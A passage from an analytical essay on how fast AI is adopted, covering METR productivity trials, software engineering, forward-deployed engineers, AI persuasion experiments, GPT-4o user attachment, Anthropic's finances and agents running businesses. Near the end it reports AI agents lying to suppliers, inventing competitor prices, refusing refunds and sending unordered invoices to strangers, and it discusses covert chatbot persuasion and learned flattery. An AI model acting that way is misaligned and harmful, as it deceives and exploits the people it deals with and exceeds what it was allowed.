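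The automation rate also gives small and large projects equal weight. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money, $1,720 out of about $144,000, because it succeeded on cheaper work. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of the paid work, even within the benchmark.

The more serious limitation for adoption is that the benchmark begins after much of the integration work is done. The freelancers who did the projects supplied the briefs and files, and Mazeika and colleagues asked them for anything that was missing. The benchmark excludes work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. The rise to 41.3% is strong evidence that agents can do many well-specified jobs, but much weaker evidence that they can work out what the job is in a disorganized workplace.

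### METR's trials of experienced programmers

METR ran its trials in real projects, with all their unwritten knowledge. In the first trial, 16 programmers did 246 tasks in software they had worked on for an average of five years (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract). METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The tools were mainly Cursor, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The 19% slowdown in this trial had a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, so even at the time its size was very uncertain.

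In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, with results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among the 47 new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the programmers who liked AI most had become hard to study.

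Some programmers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks can hide a large gain. If AI halved the time needed for five of ten equally long tasks and didn't affect the other five, the average saving would be 25%, but the measured saving would be zero for a programmer who submitted only the unaffected tasks.

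METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. Some participants now ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent was working, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The highest estimate for any of the 57 programmers was 25%, but the highest of that many noisy estimates is usually partly luck. The reanalysis suggests that programmers had some idea of where AI would help, but it can't estimate the speedup on tasks they never submitted.

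By late 2025, many programmers relied on AI so much that they wouldn't give it up for half their tasks even if paid $50 an hour, yet neither of METR's trials had found a clear gain in speed. They may have adopted AI before there was clear evidence that it helped with work like theirs. That would be easier to explain if people adopt a tool because it makes work more pleasant or because colleagues use it, rather than waiting for proof of a benefit.

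METR turned to surveys partly because the trial had broken down. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's trial had measured a slowdown in the period covered by the first figure. The survey respondents were different people from the trial participants and did different work, so the two results could both be right, but the contrast is a reason to discount the later figures too. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group.

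### What happened in software engineering

Software engineering should be the easiest profession for agents to enter, for much the same reasons AI laboratories adopted their own models so quickly. Agents now write most of the code at many firms, though their use has been uneven across the profession. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code, one of several popular agents, wrote about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code.

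The clearest increase in output is in the quantity of code. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that more code exists than ever but that less of it reaches production, the version customers use. A build assembles a program and often runs its tests, and the share of builds that succeed has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. This doesn't necessarily mean the software is worse, because an agent may submit a rough attempt, read the error message and fix the fault within minutes. A failed build therefore causes less delay than it did when a person had to return to the problem. But the systems that test code have become a bottleneck, and somebody has to expand or redesign them.

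Amdahl's law explains why so much extra code can produce only modest gains. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25–35% of the work of making software. If the share is 30% and agents double the speed of writing code, the whole job takes 85% as long and the team produces about 18% more. If writing code took no time, the team would produce 43% more. Max Levchin's claim that Affirm's engineers had become five times as productive can be right only if agents also greatly reduced the time spent on design, review and testing.

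Agents can do some of that other work, so the 43% isn't a permanent limit. However, O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers that suggests why experts remain useful. AI helped everyone equally to develop ideas outside their own field, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than experts at carrying the ideas out. A firm that replaced its experienced engineers with generalists and agents might therefore lose quality in execution, where customers would notice it.

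Employment had not collapsed by early 2026. The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) reported in February that job postings for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier. Postings don't always lead to hires, and a total for the whole profession can hide losses among beginners, where Federal Reserve economists had seen some signs of change. The figure also predates the largest recent improvements in agents. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms could already replace an engineer with an agent.

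Cheaper software might increase the demand for engineers. If agents halve the hours needed for each feature, a firm needs fewer engineers unless it builds at least twice as many features. Many firms have long lists of software they want but couldn't afford, so demand for software could easily double for a time. Demand is less likely to keep up as agents take over more of the process, since a tenfold reduction in hours would require ten times as many features to keep everyone employed.

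There is little evidence about the people who use the software, and Narayanan thought it unclear whether they were better off. METR examined seven survey respondents who claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two people are too few to generalise from, but if agents had made ordinary software several times better, the improvement should be easier for outsiders to find.

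### Why AI companies send engineers to customers

AI companies are hiring many people to install their products, which they would have less reason to do if agents could install themselves. These forward-deployed engineers, a role the data company Palantir created, work inside a customer's organisation and build the seller's product into the customer's systems. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) reports that postings for the role on the jobs site Indeed grew by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) counts more than 7,300 American postings in the first nine months of 2026.

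In May, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate business for this work, the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment. It agreed to buy a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. By July, another acquisition was expanding its staff to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

Its competitors made similar investments. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic and two investment firms had formed Ode, a company with about 160 engineers, as part of a $1.5 billion joint venture. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a $1 billion plan to place thousands of engineers with customers. In October, Hale (2026) was still describing the same push in *Thousands of specialized engineers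 deployed by AWS, Anthropic*.

OpenAI said in the announcement that "building powerful AI models is only part of the work". The engineers' work, as OpenAI describes it, closely matches the steps of adoption. They first look for where AI would be most valuable, then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers. After that they build and test a system that connects OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools, controls and procedures.

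Human labour on this scale would reach most firms slowly. If the Deployment Company had 500 engineers working in teams of five, and each customer took a team six months, it could serve 200 customers a year. Its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so reaching all of them would take ten years. More than a million businesses already use OpenAI's products. Widespread integration therefore needs far more engineers, far less work per customer, or customers who can do the work themselves.

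The hiring could have grown even if the work per customer fell. Suppose a company has 200 engineers and completes 100 installations in one year, then has 600 engineers and completes 900 the next. Its staff has tripled, but the labour per installation has fallen by two thirds. AI companies could publish the human hours per installation for customers of similar size and depth of integration, which would be more useful to forecasters than the number of job postings.

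Sellers also have commercial reasons to send people. An engineer in the customer's office can find new uses for the product and make a rival's product harder to choose. According to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*, Google says AI can automate some of what these engineers do, while its rivals spend billions of dollars hiring them. This limited claim is consistent with the benchmark results, which show agents doing well at building software but do not test negotiation with the customer's staff.

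OpenAI says its engineers will design systems that improve as new models arrive, and this could matter more than the size of its plan. If it works, a customer pays for most of the connection and redesign once, and each later model uses the setup that people have already prepared. The first installation would be slow and the later ones quick, even if agents never learned to do the preparation.

### New firms instead of converted ones

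AI use could spread without old firms changing if new firms took their customers. This possibility is the main challenge to Citadel Securities' argument of February 2026 that "Recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." Even if AI systems improve themselves, the firm argued, physical capital, energy, regulation and the pace of organisational change still limit their use. It pointed out that the share of people who use AI for work every day had been surprisingly stable, and it expected rapid automation to raise the price of computing power, perhaps until people were cheaper for some tasks.

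The economist Eric Crampton accepted much of this but questioned what followed from it. In Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), he suggested that firms built around AI might overtake slow incumbents and drive them out. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described how new businesses destroy old ones. If a few small firms took most of an industry's sales, a survey could find that most firms and workers hardly used AI even though most of the industry's output depended on it. Crampton therefore proposed weighting adoption by market share. *Lab vs. Life* raises a similar possibility and also considers firms that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

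Displacement also follows an S-curve if the ratio of new firms' sales to incumbents' sales grows by a constant percentage each year. The new firms' market share then follows the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. The slope depends on how much faster the new firms grow, not on imitation among incumbents. The table starts when new firms have 1% of the market.

| Yearly growth in new firms' sales, relative to incumbents' | Years to reach 10% of the market | Years to reach 50% |
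| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25 | 48 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 6.6 |

A relative growth rate of 50% gives about the same slope as the average imitation coefficient in the Bass model. New firms would have to sustain roughly that rate for a decade just to match the usual speed of diffusion. Software start-ups often grow faster than this when they are small, but whole groups of entrants have done so for ten years in few industries. Incumbents can also copy the new firms or buy them, which ends the displacement but speeds up adoption.

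Crampton mentions that very productive and very unproductive firms often coexist in the same industry, and takes this as a sign of how far the best could pull ahead. But this arguably counts against him, because such wide gaps wouldn't last if competition removed weak firms quickly. For AI to speed this up, it would have to create a larger gap than usual, or one that customers noticed more easily, such as a much lower price for the same service.

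The data on entry are suggestive at best. Citadel Securities' own article shows applications to start new American businesses rising rapidly, as we would expect if Crampton is right. But many applications never become firms with employees, and the total doesn't separate businesses built around AI from other businesses. Start-ups seem more willing than established companies to let AI develop products on its own. But Census figures show that firms using AI are larger than average, so measured adoption is higher when firms are weighted by size, mainly because big incumbents have adopted it.

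Comparing the market shares of firms built around AI with those of other firms would test the argument directly, but published figures that separate the two are hard to find. A useful study would follow an industry such as bookkeeping or translation, record each firm's sales and how deeply it uses AI, and then measure how much of the growth in AI-based output came from old firms changing how they work and how much from sales moving to new firms. It is plausible that AI use could spread through new firms displacing old ones that are slow to adopt it, but there is little evidence so far of how much this happens.

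### Permission from customers, partners and regulators

A new firm can avoid much of the internal work of adoption. It has no old procedures to replace and no long-serving staff who might withhold what they know. It can keep its records from the first day in a form that agents handle well. But it still has to deal with everyone outside the firm, which Bryan ranks as the hardest problem.

Bryan's example is a car manufacturer that uses an agent to negotiate with suppliers. The agent might produce a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any person could follow. Somebody would have to sign it, and it isn't obvious that a human who can't understand the contract should be liable for its terms. The supplier would also need to know that the agent represented the manufacturer. A manufacturer founded last year would face the same questions, and suppliers might trust it less because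 it has less of a reputation, which Bryan counts as part of architecture.

Bryan also compares agents with the new technologies available to a farmer in 1885. The farmer could have foreseen electric light in the kitchen and driving to market. Tractors and electric water pumps mattered much more for productivity, but they took decades. Tractors needed suitable ploughs, local dealers, mechanics, grain silos and often larger farms. A new farm could avoid the habits of old ones, but it still depended on local suppliers and services. Someone who started one in 1905 with the best machinery would still have had trouble finding a mechanic.

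How much permission a firm needs depends on what it sells. Customers of a software company can judge the finished program without caring whether an agent wrote it, which is probably one reason programming has changed so early. A firm whose agent examines patients or signs contracts needs other people to accept the agent itself. New firms should therefore displace slow adopters sooner in, say, video editing than in medicine, even if agents become equally good at both.

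## Whether AI systems can persuade people to adopt them

Many uses of AI agents need the agreement of customers, partners or regulators, which an AI system might try to win itself. Researchers have mostly tested AI persuasion on political opinions and shopping. Results for opinions may not hold for purchases, and neither may show whether AI can persuade people to use more of it. Forecasts of adoption need evidence of what people do, preferably of whether they use more AI, but the largest experiments measured opinions.

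### Changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, models told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. About two fifths of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

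Training methods affected persuasiveness more than size did. The fitted trend implied that ten times as much training compute would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Using information about the person added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a system that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. It raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o. A company therefore doesn't need a leading model to persuade people by text. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

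Opinions about candidates may be harder to move. In a study by Hause Lin and colleagues, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. AIhub reports that the effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

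| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limit reduced checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. An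 advantage that depends on writing speed may be much smaller in a sales meeting, where people talk.

Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who starts using a product after one conversation may keep using it for other reasons, but the conversation alone is unlikely to keep them interested for a year.

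### Changing what people do

Persuading people to act seems to require different methods from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But across 15 versions of the first experiment, those that changed opinions most did not produce more signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign.

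The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but produced signatures mainly among people who already supported it. If AI adoption works the same way, a persuasive assistant would have most success with people who like the idea of using AI but haven't started, and less with firms that have considered an agent and rejected it. Signing a petition also takes a minute and costs nothing, so it is a weak guide to a decision that commits a firm to months of work.

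Evidence from retail bears more directly on adoption. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on a large online retail platform in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no such help. AI-written product descriptions and better interpretation of searches added 2–3%, and AI-written advertising titles had no detectable effect. Most of the gains came from more people buying rather than larger orders. Customers didn't return more goods, so the chatbot probably wasn't just persuading them to buy things they didn't want.

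A newer trial, reported in Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), found a similar effect with a system trained to sell. It randomised 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites, and the sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% interval 5.1 to 14.9) compared with no agent. On 20 sites that also had human sales staff online, 11.26% of people who chatted with the agent bought something, against 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Each conversation with the agent cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. Tannenbaum's company sells the agent, so the results call for caution, though a vendor trying to impress customers would be unlikely to invent a tie with human staff.

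AI can have a much larger effect on *which* product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot told to promote them. With clear labels and a warning, the chatbot figure was 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant drop.

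The participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Persuasion did not clearly change how many kept the book. The chatbots had moved people from one book to another without making them want a book more. An AI company could therefore use persuasion to take customers from a rival while the total number of AI users stayed the same.

There is less evidence about votes, and it suggests that the main difficulty is getting people to talk to the AI. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million voters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, or about 1%. Nobody measured whether those conversations changed any votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found in *BallotBot* that a chatbot with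 official information about Californian referendums helped voters answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they voted. That chatbot was built to inform, so the result doesn't show what a partisan one could do.

Chatbots may persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaign methods. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though traditional methods currently reach large numbers of people more easily.

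### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think computing power gives AI a decisive advantage in chess but in relatively few real-world tasks, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The AI Futures Project replied that we have no reason to think the most persuasive people seen so far mark the limit of persuasion. It argued that someone who had only met the people of one village wouldn't have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

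The results with debaters support the AI Futures Project on this general point. AI's effect on opinions was more than 1.5 times that of the uncoached debaters, and none of the 275 people tested in the first two studies clearly beat it. If Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that trained people would match AI at changing opinions by text, they would have been wrong.

They made a narrower prediction, though, and nobody has properly tested it. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, so the closest test is the last experiment in the debater study, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, even though the canvassers came from a firm that had spent years raising money for that charity. The donors gave up money, but giving 50 pence to a cause they care about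 isn't obviously against their own interests. In the bookshop experiment, people may have ended up with worse books, but there were no human salespeople to compare with the chatbots.

A better test would have AI and professional salespeople each argue for the worse of two small investments, with the researchers repaying any losses. The human side should include teams with simple software, because Narayanan and Kapoor said the prediction applied particularly to such teams. A debater allowed to paste in AI-written facts might well catch up with AI, but much of the persuasion would then come from the AI. The narrow prediction remains open, and the view that human persuaders are already close to the limit looks doubtful.

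### Attachment to GPT-4o

People can also become attached to an AI system even if it never asks them to keep using it. GPT-4o had been the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought it back. The company retired it from ChatGPT the following February with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 posts from the campaign and finds that users wrote about both the value of a long relationship with the model and whether its replacements were good enough.

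Much of the resistance was practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of an emotional relationship in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Other users had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, and they would have to do that again with another model. This is an ordinary switching cost, like that of changing a firm's accounting software.

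Posts under a campaign's hashtag come from the people who care most, so they can't show how common such attachment is. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* puts the share of users still choosing GPT-4o each day at 0.1%. That could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The 0.1% figure may also understate how many people wanted to use GPT-4o, because *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes the restored model as an option for paying customers.

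The attachment seems to have begun as a side effect of training. Developers train assistants to give answers people like, which often means agreement and praise, so a model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, which suggests the company hadn't wanted that much flattery. Later, OpenAI shaped its models' personalities deliberately, and it says it drew on feedback from GPT-4o's users. The successors to GPT-4o have settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

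None of this shows that GPT-4o was trying to survive. It wrote its own eulogy only because OpenAI asked it to during the launch of GPT-5. But users' loyalty mattered regardless of the model's aims, because it made the company reverse a decision. One researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats the attachment as a safety concern, because users may oppose withdrawing a model that should be withdrawn.

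Companion apps have a stronger commercial reason to encourage attachment because the relationship is their product. Wu cites interviews with 18 users of one such app, Replika, for whom feeling accepted and not judged was an important part of the relationship. Suppose an app responds to every goodbye by saying it will be lonely. The company may have written that line, or training that rewarded long conversations may have produced it. Users would stay longer in either case, but a regulator could ban a scripted line much more easily than a learned behavior.

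Attachment keeps people using AI, but it also delays the spread of a new model when users refuse to give up the old one.

### Whether models favour their makers' products

The bookshop experiment shows how easily a company could make an assistant promote its own products. All five models followed the instruction to steer customers, and their effects didn't differ significantly. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide the steering, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell below 10%. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all four models followed instructions to argue for the assigned position in every conversation.

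In all these experiments, the model was instructed to have the preference. To test whether a model favours its maker without being told to, researchers could ask assistants from several companies to recommend an AI service for the same job, then swap the brand names on the descriptions. If one company's assistant kept choosing the service with that company's name, whatever the description, it would have a preference that the descriptions didn't justify.

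Even that result wouldn't show that the model has a goal. A model may favour a name because its training text praised it, or because its maker rewarded such answers in training. If the preference survived an explicit instruction to be impartial, it would be less likely that the maker was currently instructing the model to favour itself, but a habit from training would still be possible. The preference may not matter much for forecasts of total AI use, because recommending one assistant over another mostly moves existing users between them.

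### Influence on the rules

Rules can speed up adoption or stop it, so an AI company has good reason to influence them. Railway and drug companies used most of the available methods long before AI, including lobbying officials, paying for advertising and supporting research on policies they liked. People make those decisions without any involvement from the product. Lobbying may change how fast AI spreads, but it is self-driven adoption only if AI systems do a substantial part of the persuading.

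Officials who ask AI systems for advice give them a more direct way to influence their own adoption. The AI Futures Project describes this as a possible feedback loop, in which AI influences the rules that govern AI. Its main example is the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025. Several news outlets suspected that officials had used a chatbot, because four popular models recommended the same odd calculation when asked how to set tariffs. The government denied it. If the outlets were right, AI affected an important trade policy, but this is not evidence that its advice favours looser rules for AI, which the loop also requires.

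A company could also use its chatbot to change voters' minds without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters and a chatbot they had built. They chose universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as the topic, partly because AI developers have an interest in the policy as a response to unemployment. After participants had used the chatbot for four weeks, some got a version that argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

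After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation about basic income moved a comparison group by 0.49 points, about ten times as much. The chatbot found a chance to raise the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more conversations containing hidden arguments weren't persuaded more.

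Some participants noticed. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, although they didn't measurably use it less during the experiment. A company that argued harder would probably persuade more people but also annoy more. Velez and colleagues steered the chatbot with written instructions, so a model trained to persuade might do better. But the result is the best available evidence on everyday use, and it suggests that a company hoping to soften opposition to data centres, for instance, would gain little from hints in unrelated conversations.

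The GPT-4o campaign may be a more realistic example of political influence. Users who depend on a system have their own reasons to defend it, and might oppose a law restricting it just as GPT-4o users opposed OpenAI's decision. This could happen even if the system had no hidden instructions or political aim.

### How much faster adoption could be

In the generalised Bass model, successful persuasion raises the effort term x, which is 1 for a normal level of selling. The retail experiments measured purchases, so their results convert most directly into x. In Tannenbaum's trial, x would be about 1.10 if revenue rises in line with the number of buyers. Fang and colleagues report increases of up to 22% in the share of people buying, which gives an x of up to 1.22.

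Experiments with guaranteed conversations need an adjustment for the people who never have one. If a share s of potential users talks to the system in any period, and a conversation multiplies their rate of adoption by m, then on average

x = 1 + s × (m − 1)

The last two rows below assume that a conversation triples the rate of adoption. This is generous, because the effect was slightly smaller in the bookshop experiment, where people were only choosing between books. The times are calculated from the average values of p and q.

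| Assumption | x | Years until half have adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal selling effort | 1.00 | 6.5 |
| AI raises purchases by 10% | 1.10 | 6.0 |
| AI raises purchases by 22% | 1.22 | 5.4 |
| Conversations triple adoption, and 1% of people have one | 1.02 | 6.4 |
| Conversations triple adoption, and 25% of people have one | 1.50 | 4.4 |

For products that people buy online, an adoption rate 10–20% above normal is a reasonable estimate, and it would bring the halfway point forward by roughly 7 to 13 months. The effect would be proportionally smaller for firms. If integration takes ten years after the decision to adopt, even an adoption rate 22% above normal would cut the time for half the firms to finish only from 16.5 years to 15.4.

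These figures assume that AI adds to the existing sales effort. Judging by Tannenbaum's comparison, a seller that replaced its staff with an agent would gain almost nothing in persuasiveness, but the agent's low cost would let it talk to many people who currently get no help. Cheap conversations could therefore raise x more than better arguments would, if people want to have them. To double the speed of adoption, half of all potential users would need to have conversations that tripled their rate of adoption, but in Wisconsin about 1% of voters replied to the text.

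## Whether AI systems can acquire money and computing power

Money can help AI spread in two ways. An AI company can sell access to its models, spend the revenue and borrowed money on computing power, and train better models to sell. Companies already do this on an enormous scale, much as railways used income and loans from one line to build the next. An AI system could also fund its own spread by earning money and paying for the computers it runs on. That would be new, but AI systems that run small businesses have mostly lost money so far.

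### How Anthropic's revenue pays for computing power

Anthropic is a good example of the company loop because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

Growth had slowed, however, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Sustained for a year, the earlier rate would multiply revenue by 35 and the later one by less than 5. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, based on the first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion given in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between those quarters, which explains only part of the difference. Two quarters are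 very little evidence that growth has passed the steepest point of an S-curve, and revenue doesn't measure the number of users.

Anthropic spends most of the money it earns. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed this mainly to computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic kept 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, down from 19 cents in the previous quarter.

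Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments for computing. If the $895 billion were spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $90 billion a year, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The company can therefore afford these commitments only if it sells far more AI than it does now.

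Outside money covers the gap in the meantime. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, equal to more than two years of revenue at that rate. Investors provide such money because of what they expect customers to buy later, so computing capacity can grow ahead of adoption, possibly too far ahead. If sales disappoint, a company with fixed bills has a strong reason to cut prices and sell harder, which would speed up adoption even as its finances got worse.

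### Who makes the investment decisions

People make a decision at every stage of this loop. Customers decide whether to pay, executives decide how much computing power to order, and suppliers and investors decide whether to provide or fund it. They can also change their minds. inter.capital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice.

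Anthropic's models do the work that customers pay for, but they don't own the revenue or decide how to spend it. AI systems may well help prepare the forecasts behind a large chip order. That would give them some influence over the decision, though an executive still has to sign the contract and answer to shareholders for it.

An adoption model can therefore represent the company loop by letting revenue from users raise x and M, but the forecaster also has to make an assumption about outside money. If investors lose confidence, the loop could slow while the number of users is still rising.

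### From a lunchroom shop to simulated vending machines

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude was good at finding suppliers, but Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. For example, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

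Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the AI shopkeeper had newer models, better tools and an AI manager. Weekly losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering customers. The manager was less useful, since it approved about eight requests for leniency toward customers for every one it refused. People still stocked the shelves and had to approve each purchase, because the shopkeeper had no means of payment. They also had to rescue it from bad deals, including a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 American law forbids.

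Models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Running them for the year cost $810 and $104 respectively, so either could have paid for its own computing many times over. xAI's models have also improved quickly, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7.

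Some of the simulated profit came from conduct that real businesses would punish. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented lower prices from other suppliers to use in negotiations, and refused to refund customers. A real supplier who discovered this could stop delivering, and a real customer could complain to the card company.

### Businesses with real customers

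Selling to strangers has proved much harder. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a working phone app for 24 hours. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, but the agent brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

The same company then gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors, none of whom became customers. Almost every agent chose to do nothing most of the time. An agent running Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached the limits on its email accounts, so it used a payment service to send 50 strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices.

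The most recent test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used newer models and stricter rules. The models thought up 15 businesses, selling products that ranged from funeral programmes to messages from Santa, and ran them with real customers. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started on 30 November with $1,000. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

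| Model, with five businesses each | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

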